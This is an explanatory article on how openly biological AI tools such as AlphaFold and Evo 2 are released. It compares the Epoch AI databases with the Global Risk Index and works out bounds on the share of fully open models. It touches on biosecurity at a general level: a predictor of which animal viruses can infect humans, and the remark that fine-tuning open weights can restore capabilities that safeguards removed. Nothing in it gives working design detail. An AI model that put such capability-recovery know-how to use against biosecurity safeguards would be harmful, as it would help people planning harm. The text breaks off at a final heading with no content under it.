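# How openly are biological AI tools released? What the surveys show

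## What are biological AI tools, and which parts of them can be open?

Biological AI tools are AI systems that predict, design or analyse things such as proteins, genomes and pathogens. Developers train them on biological data (gene sequences, protein structures, laboratory measurements) or build them specifically for biological research. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), a paper for the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, sorts them into eight kinds, following a scheme from the research organisations RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. The kinds cover protein engineering, small molecules, genomes and genetic edits, viral vectors (modified viruses that carry genes into cells), vaccines and the immune system, the properties of pathogens, how pathogens interact with their hosts, and planning and automating experiments.

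Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps databases of AI models, uses a close variant of this scheme. It adds general-purpose biology models and research agents, which review literature or operate other tools. It also includes frontier LLMs, the most capable general-purpose language models, though these are a very different kind of tool. Most biological models in its 2026 database are small by current standards, with between tens of millions and a few billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

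### Three examples

The best-known biological AI tool is probably AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's protein structure predictor. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and that shape explains much of what the protein does. Determining one shape in the laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold 2 takes the order of the amino acids and the matching sequences of related proteins, and predicts the position of every atom heavier than hydrogen. It also estimates how far to trust the result for each amino acid. In *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) reported results from a blind test on structures that experimenters had solved but not yet made public. AlphaFold 2's median backbone error was 0.96 ångströms, which is less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4 ångströms), while the next best method's was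 2.8.

Evo 2 is a generator that the Arc Institute, a non-profit in Palo Alto, built with the chip company NVIDIA and trained on about 9 trillion letters of DNA. A user supplies a stretch of DNA and the model continues it, much as a chatbot continues a sentence. *Semantic design of functional de novo genes from a genomic language model* describes a simple test in which researchers asked earlier Evo models to complete well-known microbial genes from parts of them. Evo 2 can produce sequences about as long as whole small genomes, according to *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026). Protein generators produce sequences of amino acids instead. A user typically supplies a site on a target molecule, and the model returns a sequence that should fold into a protein that sticks to that site.

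Evo 2 can also be used as a predictor, so the kinds overlap. *Beyond the Black Box*, a study of mutations behind an inherited disorder of the blood vessels, used it this way. The study compared a normal stretch of DNA with a copy that had one letter changed, and scored the mutation as log P(changed) − log P(normal), where P is the probability that the model assigns to each sequence. The further the score falls below zero, the worse the mutation fits the patterns in natural DNA, which is some evidence that it is harmful.

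The third example, from *Identifying and prioritizing potential human-infecting viruses from their genome sequences* (Mollentze, Babayan and Streicker, 2021), is a model that predicts a property of pathogens. It takes the genome of an animal virus and returns the probability that the virus could infect people exposed to it. It uses fairly crude statistics, such as how often particular pairs of DNA or RNA letters occur and how closely the genome resembles human genes. At the cut-off the researchers chose (0.293), it correctly classified about 70% of the human-infecting viruses and about 70% of the others. These predictions are far from certain, but they are meant to help laboratories decide which viruses to test first. Laboratories that followed the model's ranking would find half of the known human-infecting viruses after checking 23% of the list, compared with 40% for a ranking based on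 taxonomy alone.

### The parts of a release

A developer who publishes a tool can publish or hold back several separate things.

| Part | What it is | What a user can do with it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The parameter values that training produced | Almost nothing without code to load them |
| Inference code | The program that runs the trained model | Study the design, but get no predictions from the trained model |
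| Training code | The program that produces the weights | Check the method, or train a new model on other data |
| Training data | The sequences, structures or measurements used in training | See what the developer included and left out, or train a model of another design |

Epoch AI records separately whether a tool's weights, inference code, training code and data are open. Some, all or none of them may be open. The Evo 2 team released all four.

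Weights and inference code together make a working tool. Anyone who has both can run the tool on their own machine, train it further on new data (fine-tuning) and pass it on without the developer seeing any of this.

Even when a tool's weights are unpublished, a technically competent user with the code, the training data and enough computing power can train a model that performs equally well, as Carter and Butchello point out. How much this matters depends on the model's size. Mollentze and colleagues trained their model on 861 genomes using gradient-boosted trees, a method an ordinary computer can handle, so withholding the trained model would keep almost nobody out. Training Evo 2 took over 2,000 high-end processors and several months, according to Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code for all domains* (2025). Few people could repeat that, so access to the weights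 matters much more. For small tools, then, an entry of "weights not public" can describe something a competent graduate student could rebuild, provided the code and data are public.

The phrase "open source" doesn't specify which components are public, because sources define it differently. Carter and Butchello report that many developers reserve it for models with public code, data and weights. Halstead, in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, a post for the Centre for the Governance of AI, applies it to tools that users can download, modify and run, even if the training data isn't public. When Epoch AI had a language model read papers and tag the tools in them, the tag "open source" meant that the training code was public. The meaning of "fully open" also varies, because it means that every component on a given list is public, and the lists differ.

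The licence is the legal text that sets out what a user may do with the files. The MIT licence, a common permissive one, lets people use, change and redistribute software if they keep the copyright notice and the licence text. Other licences forbid commercial use or redistribution. The files don't enforce these terms, so the licence probably matters very little to someone planning a crime, though it matters a good deal to a drug company.

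AlphaFold 3 also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA and small molecules, and Google DeepMind released its parts on different terms. The paper came out in May 2024 with a description of the algorithm and a free web server for non-commercial users. The inference code followed that November (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024, *Addendum*), under a Creative Commons licence that rules out commercial use, according to Elofsson's *AlphaFold3 at CASP16*. The weights required Google's permission, and non-commercial terms covered even the model's outputs. VentureBeat's headline, *Google DeepMind open sources AlphaFold 3 ushering in a new era*, was therefore true of only one of the four parts, the code. Under a strict definition of "open source", which does not allow a ban on commercial use, the code does not qualify either.

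### Using a tool without its files

A tool's release mode is the way its developer lets others use it, and offering files to download is one such mode. The simplest alternative is a web page where the user pastes in a sequence and the developer's computers do the work. The AlphaFold 3 server at first allowed ten predictions a day and later twenty, according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use* (2024). A programming interface, or API, lets a researcher's own program send thousands of queries to the hosted tool. The blood-vessel study scored 565 mutations with Evo 2 through an API that NVIDIA hosts, so its author did not need a copy of the model.

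Some developers give access only to people they have chosen. In April 2026, OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, a language model for biology and drug discovery, to members of a trusted access programme whose early partners included the drug companies Amgen and Moderna. Others, such as Isomorphic Labs and Nabla, keep their latest models for private use (Teran, 2026, *AIxBio Horizon Scan*). Some developers release different versions of a model in different ways. EvolutionaryScale offered its protein model ESM3 through an API and released a smaller version, ESM3-open, for academics to download.

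Managed access is any form of release in which the developer decides who may use a tool and for what. Under the scheme that Carter and Butchello propose, a tool at the second of four risk levels would be open to everyone through an API, while the full files would go only to identifiable users with a legitimate affiliation. The looser rule for the API makes sense because the host can count queries, flag odd ones, ask users questions and refuse requests. The label "API access" does not show whether a given host does any of this.

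Offering a tool through an API does not always mean fewer users, because running a downloaded model takes hardware and some skill that a good web page does not require. Carter and Butchello therefore distinguish "openness" from "accessibility". A biologist who cannot program may well get more from a closed tool with a decent interface than from public files.

### Safeguards

A safeguard is a concrete measure against misuse, such as leaving dangerous sequences out of the training data, filtering outputs or checking who may use the tool. Epoch AI doesn't count a statement in a paper that its authors considered the risks and judged the benefits larger. It also doesn't count routine data cleaning, unless the developers removed something for safety.

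A fully open model can still have safeguards. Evo 2's developers excluded pathogens that infect humans and other complex organisms from the training data, then released everything. This safeguard may not last. Epoch AI warns that anyone with the weights can fine-tune a model on the missing kind of data and recover the capability, and Halstead argues more generally that users can strip safeguards from open models easily and cheaply. A filter on a developer's own server is harder to remove because users never have a copy of it.

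### Why biologists share, and why biosecurity researchers watch

Biologists have ordinary reasons to publish their tools. Other scientists cannot check a result if they cannot run the model behind it, and most journals and many funders require open code and data. Publishing also lets others reuse a tool. Of the 1,196 models in Epoch AI's 2026 database, 253 are fine-tuned versions of an earlier model, and 58 of those start from the ESM-2 family of protein models. *Infectome Landscape of Rodents and Shrews in Guangdong Province Reveals Diverse Pathogens* applied the virus predictor, with its original cut-off, to viruses from wild animals in southern China. Sharing files is also cheap, whereas hosting a tool means paying for computers and for staff to maintain it. Checking users takes even more staff, which is hard for a university group with high turnover.

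Biosecurity researchers worry about these tools because the same output can be used to help or to harm. Carter and Butchello give the example of a tool that helps vaccine developers judge how deadly an emerging virus is or how readily it spreads, but that could also help someone design a more dangerous variant. Releasing a tool's weights is a particular concern because it can't be undone. Once other people have downloaded the weights, deleting the original doesn't remove their copies. A developer who runs the tool on a server can still shut it down or add a filter later.

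Researchers disagree about how much risk biological tools pose. Halstead thinks most pose limited risk and that novices would struggle to use the worrying ones, although Teran reports that coding agents have since lowered that barrier. Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, expected design tools to help mainly skilled and well-funded groups, and doubted that access controls would stop such groups, since they often have legitimate access or know how to get round restrictions. Sandbrink still favoured controlled access for some tools, partly because language models might make them usable by many more people.

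People can also wrongly assume that a release was closed for safety. When AlphaFold 3 appeared without its code, the editor-in-chief of *Nature* seemed to suggest that biosecurity was a reason. The ASBMB essay *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source* objects that DeepMind never explicitly gave that reason, and DeepMind's sister company Isomorphic Labs had drugs to develop with the technology.

### Before anyone had counted

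Most of this debate assumed that biological tools were open. A table in Sandbrink's June 2023 paper compares language models with design tools and describes most design tools as "developed in a very distributed and open-source manner". The text lists ProGen2, Ankh, ESM-2 and AlphaFold 2 from companies, and the work of the Baker Lab, an academic group at the University of Washington, as open source. The claim about most design tools was not based on an inventory.

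The description was reasonable coming from someone who knew the field, but these were some of the most famous tools of the day. Tools that anyone can download are more likely to become famous, so famous tools are a poor sample of the rest. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (2023) described such tools as "often" developed in an open-source manner, and Halstead later made a similar claim about the "vast majority" of cutting-edge ones, again without a count. Testing these claims requires listing the tools and recording which parts of each one its developer has released. A few research organisations have been doing this since 2024.

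## Which inventories exist, and how did they choose their tools?

Most of the published figures on openness come from three inventories. Epoch AI made two of them, in early 2025 and April 2026. RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience made the third, the Global Risk Index, in September 2025. Epoch AI and the index team had different aims and so chose their tools differently, which means that percentages from different lists often can't be compared.

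### Epoch AI's first lists

*Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* (Epoch AI, 2024) covers nearly a hundred models. Epoch AI collected them to see which came near a reporting threshold in the White House's October 2023 executive order. The order required developers to report any model trained mainly on biological sequences with more than 10²³ computing operations. One protein model, xTrimoPGLM-100B, was trained with about six times that many. Epoch AI also recorded each model's purpose, its training data and whether its weights were public.

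Epoch AI also remarked that anyone could download the code and weights of the vast majority of the models on this list. But the places Epoch AI searched would mostly turn up open models, even if many other models in the field were closed. One source was the popular public protein models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Another was ProteinGym, a benchmark whose makers compared many models on the same tests, which is hard to do with a model that its developer keeps private. Epoch AI also used a second benchmark's leaderboard, tables in review articles, and entrants to two rounds of CASP, the protein structure prediction contest that AlphaFold 2 later won.

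Sentinel Bio, a funder of biosecurity work, then paid for a bigger list, which Villalobos and Atanasov (2025) presented in *Announcing our expanded biology AI coverage*. The list had over 360 models, with priority given to recent ones at the frontier of capability, scale or scientific impact.

Epoch AI's *Biology AI Models Documentation* set loose formal entry conditions. A model needed reliable documentation, it had to learn from data, and its developers had to have actually trained it directly on biological data, such as sequences, molecular structures, cell measurements, or properties like pathogenicity. A great many models would meet these conditions, so inclusion depended in practice on an informal search. Epoch AI's staff reviewed the literature, went through the bibliographies of notable papers, added high-profile models from leading companies, and took suggestions. They tried to cover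 the most historically important models and the significant ones from 2023 and 2024, but expected to have missed some important ones.

Epoch AI's staff listed the models they thought worth recording, which is a reasonable way to build a reference work but doesn't produce a representative sample. A percentage calculated from the list describes only those models, which are likely to be larger and better known than the typical biological tool.

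Accounts also differ on the size of the list. Villalobos and Atanasov gave "360+", Epoch AI counted 368 models on 1 June 2025, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review written for policymakers, has 375. These counts probably come from the same list at different dates, since Epoch AI updates the downloadable file daily.

A bigger problem is that many entries are incomplete. Epoch AI had recorded the developer's country for 97% of the 368 models, but the number of parameters for only 43% and an estimate of training compute for 40%. It had filled in the field for model access for 87 models (24%) and the one for training code access for 62 (17%). An empty field doesn't mean the developer withheld anything, so the share of models counted as open could change a lot depending on whether someone divides by all 368 models or only the 87 with model access recorded.

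Anyone can download the list. Epoch AI keeps back the details of safeguards, which researchers can request by email, because it considers them sensitive.

### The Global Risk Index

Webster, Moulange and colleagues (2025) compiled the *Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools* to find out which tools might be most useful to someone planning harm. They needed to search widely, so as not to miss anything worrying, and then narrow the results to a group small enough to examine tool by tool.

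*Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026), a set of webinar slides, describes how the team chose its tools. After settling on eight categories, the team found 890 tools in a literature search, added 196 that experts suggested, and found another 45 in a targeted search, for a total of 1,131 different tools. It shortlisted 367 that might have frontier capabilities, then picked 57 finalists, which Zakaria calls a "minimal set".

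The experts' suggestions strengthen this method. Biologists can name tools they know from nearby laboratories, including ones a keyword search would miss because the papers don't use the expected words.

The last step, choosing the 57, matters most for the statistics. The team tried to balance the tasks within each category, the types of tool and their architectures, and the capabilities that someone could misuse. If ten excellent protein generators did roughly the same job, for example, a team that wanted variety might include two and give the other places to different kinds of tool. This is a good way to explore a range of risks, but it means the 57 are neither a random sample of the 1,131 nor simply the most capable tools. With so few tools, each one also accounts for almost two percentage points.

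The index's figures on openness cover these 57 finalists, or smaller groups among them, not the thousand or more tools in the original search. This is easy to miss because authors usually give both numbers together. The team has published broader results, such as release dates and countries of origin, for the whole collection. The tools came from 76 countries and the finalists from 24, and most of the finalists had appeared in the 18 months before the research.

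There are two published totals for the search, both covering 76 countries. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, give 1,107 tools, whereas Zakaria gives 1,131. Neither source explains the difference of 24 tools. The team may have removed duplicates or added late finds between versions. Zakaria's slide that breaks the total into 890, 196 and 45 is marked "not cleared for public release", so those may be working numbers. The difference is about 2% and doesn't affect the openness figures, since both sources give 57 finalists.

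The index does not name the finalists. Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues (2026), in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, take this to be deliberate, since a public list of the most worrying tools could help people who want to do harm. Without the names, nobody outside the team can check a finalist's files to see whether the index described its release correctly. Manlangit and colleagues also needed the names to study how far American and British rules cover such tools, and had to use protein models from Epoch AI's databases as a stand-in.

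### Epoch AI's second database

Atanasov, Zanichelli and Denain published Epoch AI's second database on 26 April 2026, again with funding from Sentinel Bio. This time they used a systematic search and published the search terms, so another group could repeat much of the work. The database isn't fully independent of the Global Risk Index, because Epoch AI borrowed the index's categories and got the first version of its keywords from RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience.

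Epoch AI searched Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, two large indexes of academic papers, and ChemRxiv, where chemists post papers before peer review. On Semantic Scholar, a paper had to match one phrase about biology and one about computing, such as "capsid design" and "deep learning" for viral vectors. After removing duplicates, Epoch AI had about 34,000 candidate papers.

Too many of these papers were irrelevant for people to sort them all by hand, so Epoch AI used language models. First, GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, classified each paper as "yes", "no" or "maybe" from its title and abstract. Epoch AI kept the maybes because losing a relevant paper seemed worse than screening another full text. The second stage did the same with the full paper.

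The second stage required the papers themselves, and Epoch AI couldn't retrieve 643 of them automatically. Staff downloaded 478 of these by hand. Epoch AI excluded the remaining 165, which were sold individually.

Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash then extracted the details of each tool from the papers that had passed both stages, producing a database of 1,196 models. Staff reviewed 72 of these by hand and also checked every entry that reported a safeguard. For the other 1,124 models, or 94% of the database, the information on openness is what Gemini extracted from the paper. Epoch AI says it refined its instructions over several runs, but it gives no error rate for the screening or the extraction.

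Each entry in the database is a model, which isn't quite the same as a tool or a paper. Epoch AI's instructions were to list official variants separately, so a group that publishes small, medium and large versions of one model can account for three entries. If it releases all three in the same way, one release decision is counted three times. Epoch AI doesn't give percentages by paper or by developer, which would show how much this affects the results.

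#### The 72 notable models

Epoch AI called a model notable if it met at least one of these criteria:

- its creators were noteworthy in biology, AI or a related field
- its page on the code-sharing site GitHub had more than 1,000 stars, which are roughly users' bookmarks
- its paper had over 100 citations
- its paper appeared in *Nature* or *Science*
- Epoch AI considered it notable for some other reason.

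Two of these criteria leave a lot to judgement. Epoch AI's instructions for the extraction counted anyone at Harvard, Stanford, MIT, Oxford or Cambridge as a notable creator, and treated journals such as *PNAS* and *Nature Communications* as prominent publishers. Far more than 72 of the 1,196 models would probably meet those definitions. Staff presumably narrowed the group afterwards, though Epoch AI doesn't explain how. The citation rule is demanding because a model released after the September 2024 cut-off had at most about 17 months to collect 100 citations before Epoch AI counted them on 2 February 2026.

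Epoch AI doesn't give the number of frontier LLMs in the database, but the safeguard rates it reports for them, for other models and for the whole database imply a little over 20. That's under 2% of the 1,196 models, so they barely affect percentages for the whole database. But they probably all carry the "notable" label, in which case they make up nearly a third of the 72 notable models. A statement about "notable biological models" can then be largely about chatbots from a few large companies.

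#### The September 2024 cut-off

The second database is meant to continue from the first, covering models from around September 2024 onwards. The cutoff is slightly imprecise because Epoch AI usually treats the publication date as the release date, and a tool may circulate well before its paper appears in a journal. The protein model ESM3 is in both databases, so adding their totals would not give the number of biological AI tools.

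Comparing the two databases to find a trend is also risky. The earlier list included only models trained on biological data, while the later one also includes research agents that only send instructions to an existing language model. The earlier list covered models of cells, but the later one has no separate category for them and excludes programs that interpret sequencing data and have no design purpose. The earlier list also favoured prominent models, while the later one was meant to include obscure ones too. These changes could explain some or all of any difference in the share of open models.

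### What the selection rules leave out

Drug and biotechnology companies build in-house models that they never describe in public. Epoch AI acknowledges that it has limited insight into these, and the other inventories can't have much more. The inventories count a model as closed if a company publishes a paper about it but withholds the model, and they leave out models that companies never disclose. The figures therefore overstate how open biological AI is as a whole, perhaps by a lot, since nobody knows how many in-house tools there are. They're a better guide to how openly developers release the tools they choose to disclose.

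Some developers release a tool on GitHub or a web page without publishing a paper. Epoch AI's 2026 search looked for papers, so it could include such a tool only if staff already knew of it and considered it notable. The experts who advised the Global Risk Index may have identified a few more. Many of these tools are presumably open, since posting the code is often the only way anyone would hear of them. Leaving them out would therefore make the field look more closed than it is, partly offsetting the effect of leaving out in-house tools.

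The 2026 database left out 165 papers that were behind a paywall. Authors who post no free copy of their paper may also be less likely to post their code, so leaving these papers out may have made tools look more open than they are. The effect is probably small, because some of the papers would have failed the second screening anyway.

Epoch AI's search terms are all in English, so it could easily miss a Chinese group that publishes only in Chinese. China and the United States together account for most of the models in the 2026 database.

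The 2026 database covers recent releases, but biologists keep using older tools after newer ones come out. The models that developers most often fine-tune include ESM-2, ProtBERT and AlphaFold 2, all from 2022 or earlier. Manlangit and colleagues found the later members of the RFdiffusion family of protein generators in Epoch AI's protein engineering data, but the original RFdiffusion only in its general database. They couldn't find ProteinMPNN at all. This program, which proposes amino-acid sequences for a given protein shape, is one of the most widely used tools in protein design. It dates from 2022, so the cut-off explains its absence from the newer database, but its absence from the older one looks like an omission.

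The gap for older tools matters most for assessing misuse, because someone who wants to design a protein today can use any tool that is still available for download, including those from before September 2024. None of the inventories weights tools by how many people use them, so in a percentage of the 1,196 models, a program with thousands of users counts as much as one that nobody uses.

### Two related projects

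The *Biosecurity Statements Repository* collects statements about biosecurity. It is useful for seeing what such statements contain, but it isn't designed to show how common they are among biological tools in general. It records some details that Epoch AI's databases lack, such as whether users have to pay and whether there is a free trial or version. It also records whether users must verify their identity to get access. Its tool categories come partly from the Global Risk Index.

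RAND is working on a successor to the index because it regards existing assessments as mostly static. *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* describes a website that RAND would update continuously. Automated web searches would eventually detect new tools soon after release. A specialised language model would first sort the tools using their technical descriptions, and experts would review those that seemed to matter most. RAND also plans a calculator that would let developers estimate a model's risk from its characteristics and their release plans.

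The public would see summaries, while the detailed assessments would go only to trusted governments, so outsiders still couldn't check the verdict on a particular tool. But if RAND applies the same rules every year, the observatory could show whether developers are becoming more or less open, which the existing inventories can't do reliably.

### The three main inventories compared

| | Epoch AI, 2025 | Global Risk Index | Epoch AI, 2026 |
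|---|---|---|---|
| **Maker** | Epoch AI | RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience | Epoch AI |
| **Funder** | Sentinel Bio | None named in RAND's slides | Sentinel Bio |
| **Date** | Early 2025, with later updates | September 2025 | 26 April 2026 |
| **Period covered** | No fixed start; emphasis on 2023 and 2024 | At least 2019 to 2024 | From about September 2024 |
| **Number of tools** | Over 360 at launch; 368 in June 2025; later cited as 375 | 1,107 or 1,131 in the search; 367 shortlisted; 57 finalists | 1,196, of which staff reviewed 72 by hand |
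| **Selection rule** | Staff judgement, favouring recent models at the frontier of capability, scale or impact | Literature search, expert suggestions and targeted search, then a varied set of frontier tools | Keyword search for papers, then two rounds of AI screening; known notable models and frontier LLMs added |
| **Fields recorded** | Developer, country, task, training data, parameters, compute, access to model and code, safeguards; many entries incomplete | Release date, country, misuse-relevant capabilities, maturity and availability | Category, developer, training data, parameters, base model, access to each component, safeguards |
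| **What is public** | The full list, except details of safeguards | Methods and summary results; finalists not named | The full list, search terms and AI instructions, except details of safeguards |

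## How many biological AI tools are fully open?

Nobody has published a figure for this. Epoch AI's 2026 database comes closest, because it records the parts of a release separately. But Epoch AI has published only a percentage for each part, not the share of models with every part open. These are the percentages for all 1,196 models:

| What the developer offers | Share of the 1,196 models | Approximate number |
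|---|---|---|
| Open inference code | 58% | 690 |
| Open data | 46% | 550 |
| Open training code | 28% | 335 |
| Open weights | 23% | 275 |
| Access only through an API | 3.8% | 45 |

One model can appear in several of the first four rows. Fewer than half of the models share their data. Most share code for running the model, but only 28% share the code for training it. Epoch AI therefore slightly overstates these results when it says in its heading that most models share their code and data.

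The Global Risk Index has a much higher figure. According to Chan and colleagues, 47 of its 57 finalist tools (82.5%) had at least one open-source component.

### Why the two surveys don't contradict each other

Having at least one open component is a much easier test to meet than having a specific one. If four tools each released only one of four components, and each released a different one, a survey could report that 100% had at least one open component, 25% had open weights, or none were fully open, depending on what it measured.

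Epoch AI's figures give a range for the easier test, which is having at least one open part. At least 58% of its models pass, because that many have open inference code. The share could be as high as 100%, because the four percentages add up to 155% and could cover every model if they overlapped as little as possible. The index's 82.5% falls within this range, so the two results would be compatible even if both teams had studied the same tools.

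The two surveys covered different tools, and Epoch AI's included more obscure ones. The index team also assessed each finalist's availability individually, so it could look at a tool's web page or code repository, whereas most of Epoch AI's entries are based on the paper alone. Either difference could make the index's figure higher. Chan and colleagues don't list the components the index team counted, which may also differ from Epoch AI's.

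### Working out the share that is fully open

Definitions of full openness differ mainly on whether developers must release the training data. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI*, a 2026 paper on terminology, reserves "fully open source AI" for systems whose developers release the training data, architecture, training code, weights and documentation. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, accepts sufficiently detailed information about the data instead of the data itself. In Epoch AI's database, "fully open" would most naturally mean that all four of the parts it records are open.

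All of these definitions require open weights, and 23% of models have them on Epoch AI's figures, so at most 23% can be fully open. The share would be that high only if every model with open weights also had open inference code, training code and data.

The share of fully open models could be as low as zero. In the database, 28% of models have open training code and 23% have open weights. These shares add up to only 51%, so the two groups might not overlap, in which case no model would have all four parts open.

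The same reasoning works for any set of percentages. If the shares of models with each of the four parts open are a, b, c and d, the share with all four open is at most the smallest of them. It is at least a + b + c + d − 3, or zero if that is negative. This lower limit is 1 minus the sum of the shares lacking each part, because a model that lacks any part isn't fully open. In Epoch AI's database, 42% of models lack open inference code, 54% lack open data, 72% lack open training code and 77% lack open weights. These add up to 245%, so every model could lack at least one part. The formula gives 0.58 + 0.46 + 0.28 + 0.23 − 3 = −1.45, so the lower limit is zero.

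Some other combinations are also worth calculating:

| Which parts are open | Lowest possible share | Share if the parts were unrelated | Highest possible share |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of the four | 58% | 87% | 100% |
| Weights and inference code | 0% | 13% | 23% |
| Training code and data | 0% | 13% | 28% |
| All four | 0% | 2% | 23% |

The third column is based on the assumption that developers who share one part are no more likely than other developers to share another. This is almost certainly wrong, because groups that publish weights usually publish the code to load them too. So the real share of fully open models is probably above 2%, and the share with at least one open part is probably below 87%.

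The second and third rows matter most to someone who wants to run or rebuild a tool. Together they cover at most 51% of the database, and less if any models fall into both groups. So according to Epoch AI's records, an outsider could run or rebuild at most about half of these models from the published parts, although 58% have open inference code.

The public version of Epoch AI's database lists each model's accessibility tags, so it should be possible to replace these ranges with exact numbers by counting the models that have all the relevant tags. But the count would be only as accurate as the tags, and there are good reasons to think that many are missing.

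### How a language model decided what was open

For each model, Gemini 3.0 Flash could choose from six tags: "open source", "open weights", "open data", "API access", "web interface" and "unreleased". Epoch AI required a quote from the paper that directly supported each tag. If the paper didn't describe access, Gemini had to leave the field empty. Epoch AI specifically warned against choosing "unreleased" without explicit evidence.

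Requiring a quotation makes it harder for a language model to make things up, but it also leaves the meaning of an empty field unclear. The developer may have refused to share the model, or may have put it online without mentioning it in the paper. Both cases seem to count as "not open" in the published percentages. When Epoch AI leaves out models with missing information, it normally gives the smaller total, such as 865 models with a known organisation. It gives none for openness, so those percentages presumably cover all 1,196 models.

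If one in five of the roughly 920 models without an "open weights" tag actually had downloadable weights, the true share of models with downloadable weights would be 38% instead of 23%. The upper limit for full openness would also rise, to 28%, because training code would then be the scarcest part. The range of 0 to 23% describes what Epoch AI recorded, and the real share of fully open models could be higher.

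Weights are especially easy to miss. Many papers say something like "code is available on GitHub", and the repository may also contain the weights. Under the quotation rule, that sentence supports a code tag but not a weights tag. Epoch AI prompted Gemini to add both tags when a paper mentioned both, but Gemini worked from the paper and didn't open the repository.

The percentages suggest that this happened. At least 35% of the models (58% minus 23%) have open inference code but no open weights on record. Some of their developers may have published training code so that users could produce their own weights. But only 28% of all models have open training code, so at least 7%, or roughly 80 models, have open inference code but neither weights nor training code on record. A few groups probably did release only inference code, but it seems more likely that most of these repositories contain weights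 or training code that the papers didn't mention.

#### Releases that come after the paper

Developers often publish a paper first and release the files later. AlphaFold 3's inference code, for example, came out six months after the original paper, so anyone who classified the tool from that paper would have missed it.

*Learning Biological Hierarchies in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026), a more recent example, appeared too late for Epoch AI's database. It includes a checklist from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, that asks whether the paper provides open access to its data and code. The paper answers "no" and explains that both will be released once the conference accepts it. The checklist's guidelines allow this answer and bar reviewers from rejecting a paper simply because it has no code, unless the code is central to the contribution.

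It isn't obvious how Gemini should tag a promise like this one. Under Epoch AI's instructions, a statement of intent doesn't count as a safeguard, but there is no such rule for openness. Gemini might leave the field empty, in which case the database would miss a later release. It might also treat the promise as a release, which would make the database wrong if the release never happened.

There are errors in both directions. Some papers link to repositories that are empty, broken or too badly documented to use, and these would still count as open. Farrell, Adamidi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open and Sustainable AI* that poor reusability and reproducibility have eroded trust in AI research in the life sciences. Still, the quotation rule causes a fairly strong undercount, especially for weights, and this is probably the larger error.

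#### Two tags that are hard to interpret

Epoch AI doesn't explain where its 58% figure for inference code, the highest of the four, came from. Only one of the six tags, "open source", is about code, and Epoch AI defined it as public training code. Epoch AI mentions separate extraction runs for safeguards and categories, but none for inference code.

One plausible explanation is that Gemini applied the "open source" tag to almost any model with a repository, since the definition accepts training code released as a public repository or software package. Someone could later have split those models by what their repositories were for. Another explanation is that the published instructions aren't the exact version that produced the final data. Either way, nobody can reproduce the 58% from the published instructions, so it is less trustworthy than the other figures.

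The "open data" tag has a different problem, because Epoch AI's instructions don't specify whether developers can just name a public database or must publish the exact examples they trained on. Many biological models learn from public databases, and 159 of the models in Epoch AI's database used the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of protein structures. Epoch AI has some information about training data for 1,009 models, or 84% of the total, but counts the data as open for only 46%, so describing the data evidently wasn't always enough to earn the tag. Knowing which public database a model used may be enough to build a similar model, but not an exact copy.

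#### The same problem in the earlier database

In Epoch AI's first list, the access field is filled in for only 87 of 368 models (24%). This figure is easy to mistake for an openness rate because the documentation's table of fields prints it next to the words "Open weights (unrestricted)", which are just an example entry for a DNA language model called DNABERT. The 24% is also very close to the 23% in the 2026 database.

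If all 87 of those entries recorded open weights, the true share for the whole list could be anywhere from 24% to 100%, because the other 281 models might or might not have open weights. If none of the 87 did, the share could be from zero to 76%. The two numbers therefore aren't evidence that openness has stayed the same.

### Why weights are scarcer than code

Some of the gap between code and weights is probably real, even if Epoch AI's method exaggerates it. When a model takes little compute to retrain, its developers may think releasing the code and data is enough.

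Epoch AI estimates training compute for only a small subset of the models it covers, and the estimates range from about 10¹⁷ to 10²⁴ operations. It compares the bottom of the range to a day on a single graphics processor, but its own method for estimating compute suggests even less. In a worked example, it assumes that a V100, a data-centre chip, can do 1.25 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and that training uses 30% of this capacity. At that rate, 10¹⁷ operations would take about 45 minutes. The developer of such a model has little reason to host the weights, because users could train it themselves.

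DNABERT was more demanding to train. Its developers described the training as resource-intensive, and it took about 25 days on eight NVIDIA 2080 Ti graphics cards, which are sold mainly for gaming. A university laboratory could repeat that, but most users would much rather download the trained model. The largest training runs, at 10²⁴ operations, cost millions of dollars.

Retraining a model also requires training code, which Epoch AI recorded for only 28% of the models in its database. Low training costs therefore can't explain most of the missing weights unless many more repositories contain training code than the database shows, or developers expect users to write their own from the description in the paper. An experienced programmer might be able to write the code for a simple model in a few days.

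Some entries in the database have no weights to publish because they are research agents that run on an existing language model, but these can explain only a small part of the shortage of open weights. Epoch AI doesn't give the number of agents. Protein engineering, small molecules, genetic modification and general-purpose models make up roughly three quarters of the database. Even if every other entry were an agent without weights, only about 31% of the entries in those four categories would have open weights.

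Releasing code without weights is common in at least one other science. *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026) examined papers on AI models for satellite imagery and similar data and found that 39% released no weights. About half of these, or 19% of all the papers, had a public code repository.

Still, 61% of the geospatial papers released weights, compared with 23% of the models in Epoch AI's database. The comparison is rough because one study counts papers and the other counts models. Geospatial foundation models are also general models meant for other researchers to adapt, so publishing one without its weights has little point. Many biological models do a single job, such as predicting whether a small molecule will bind to a particular protein. Their developers may see the method as the useful contribution and the trained model as a by-product.

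### How often do developers restrict access?

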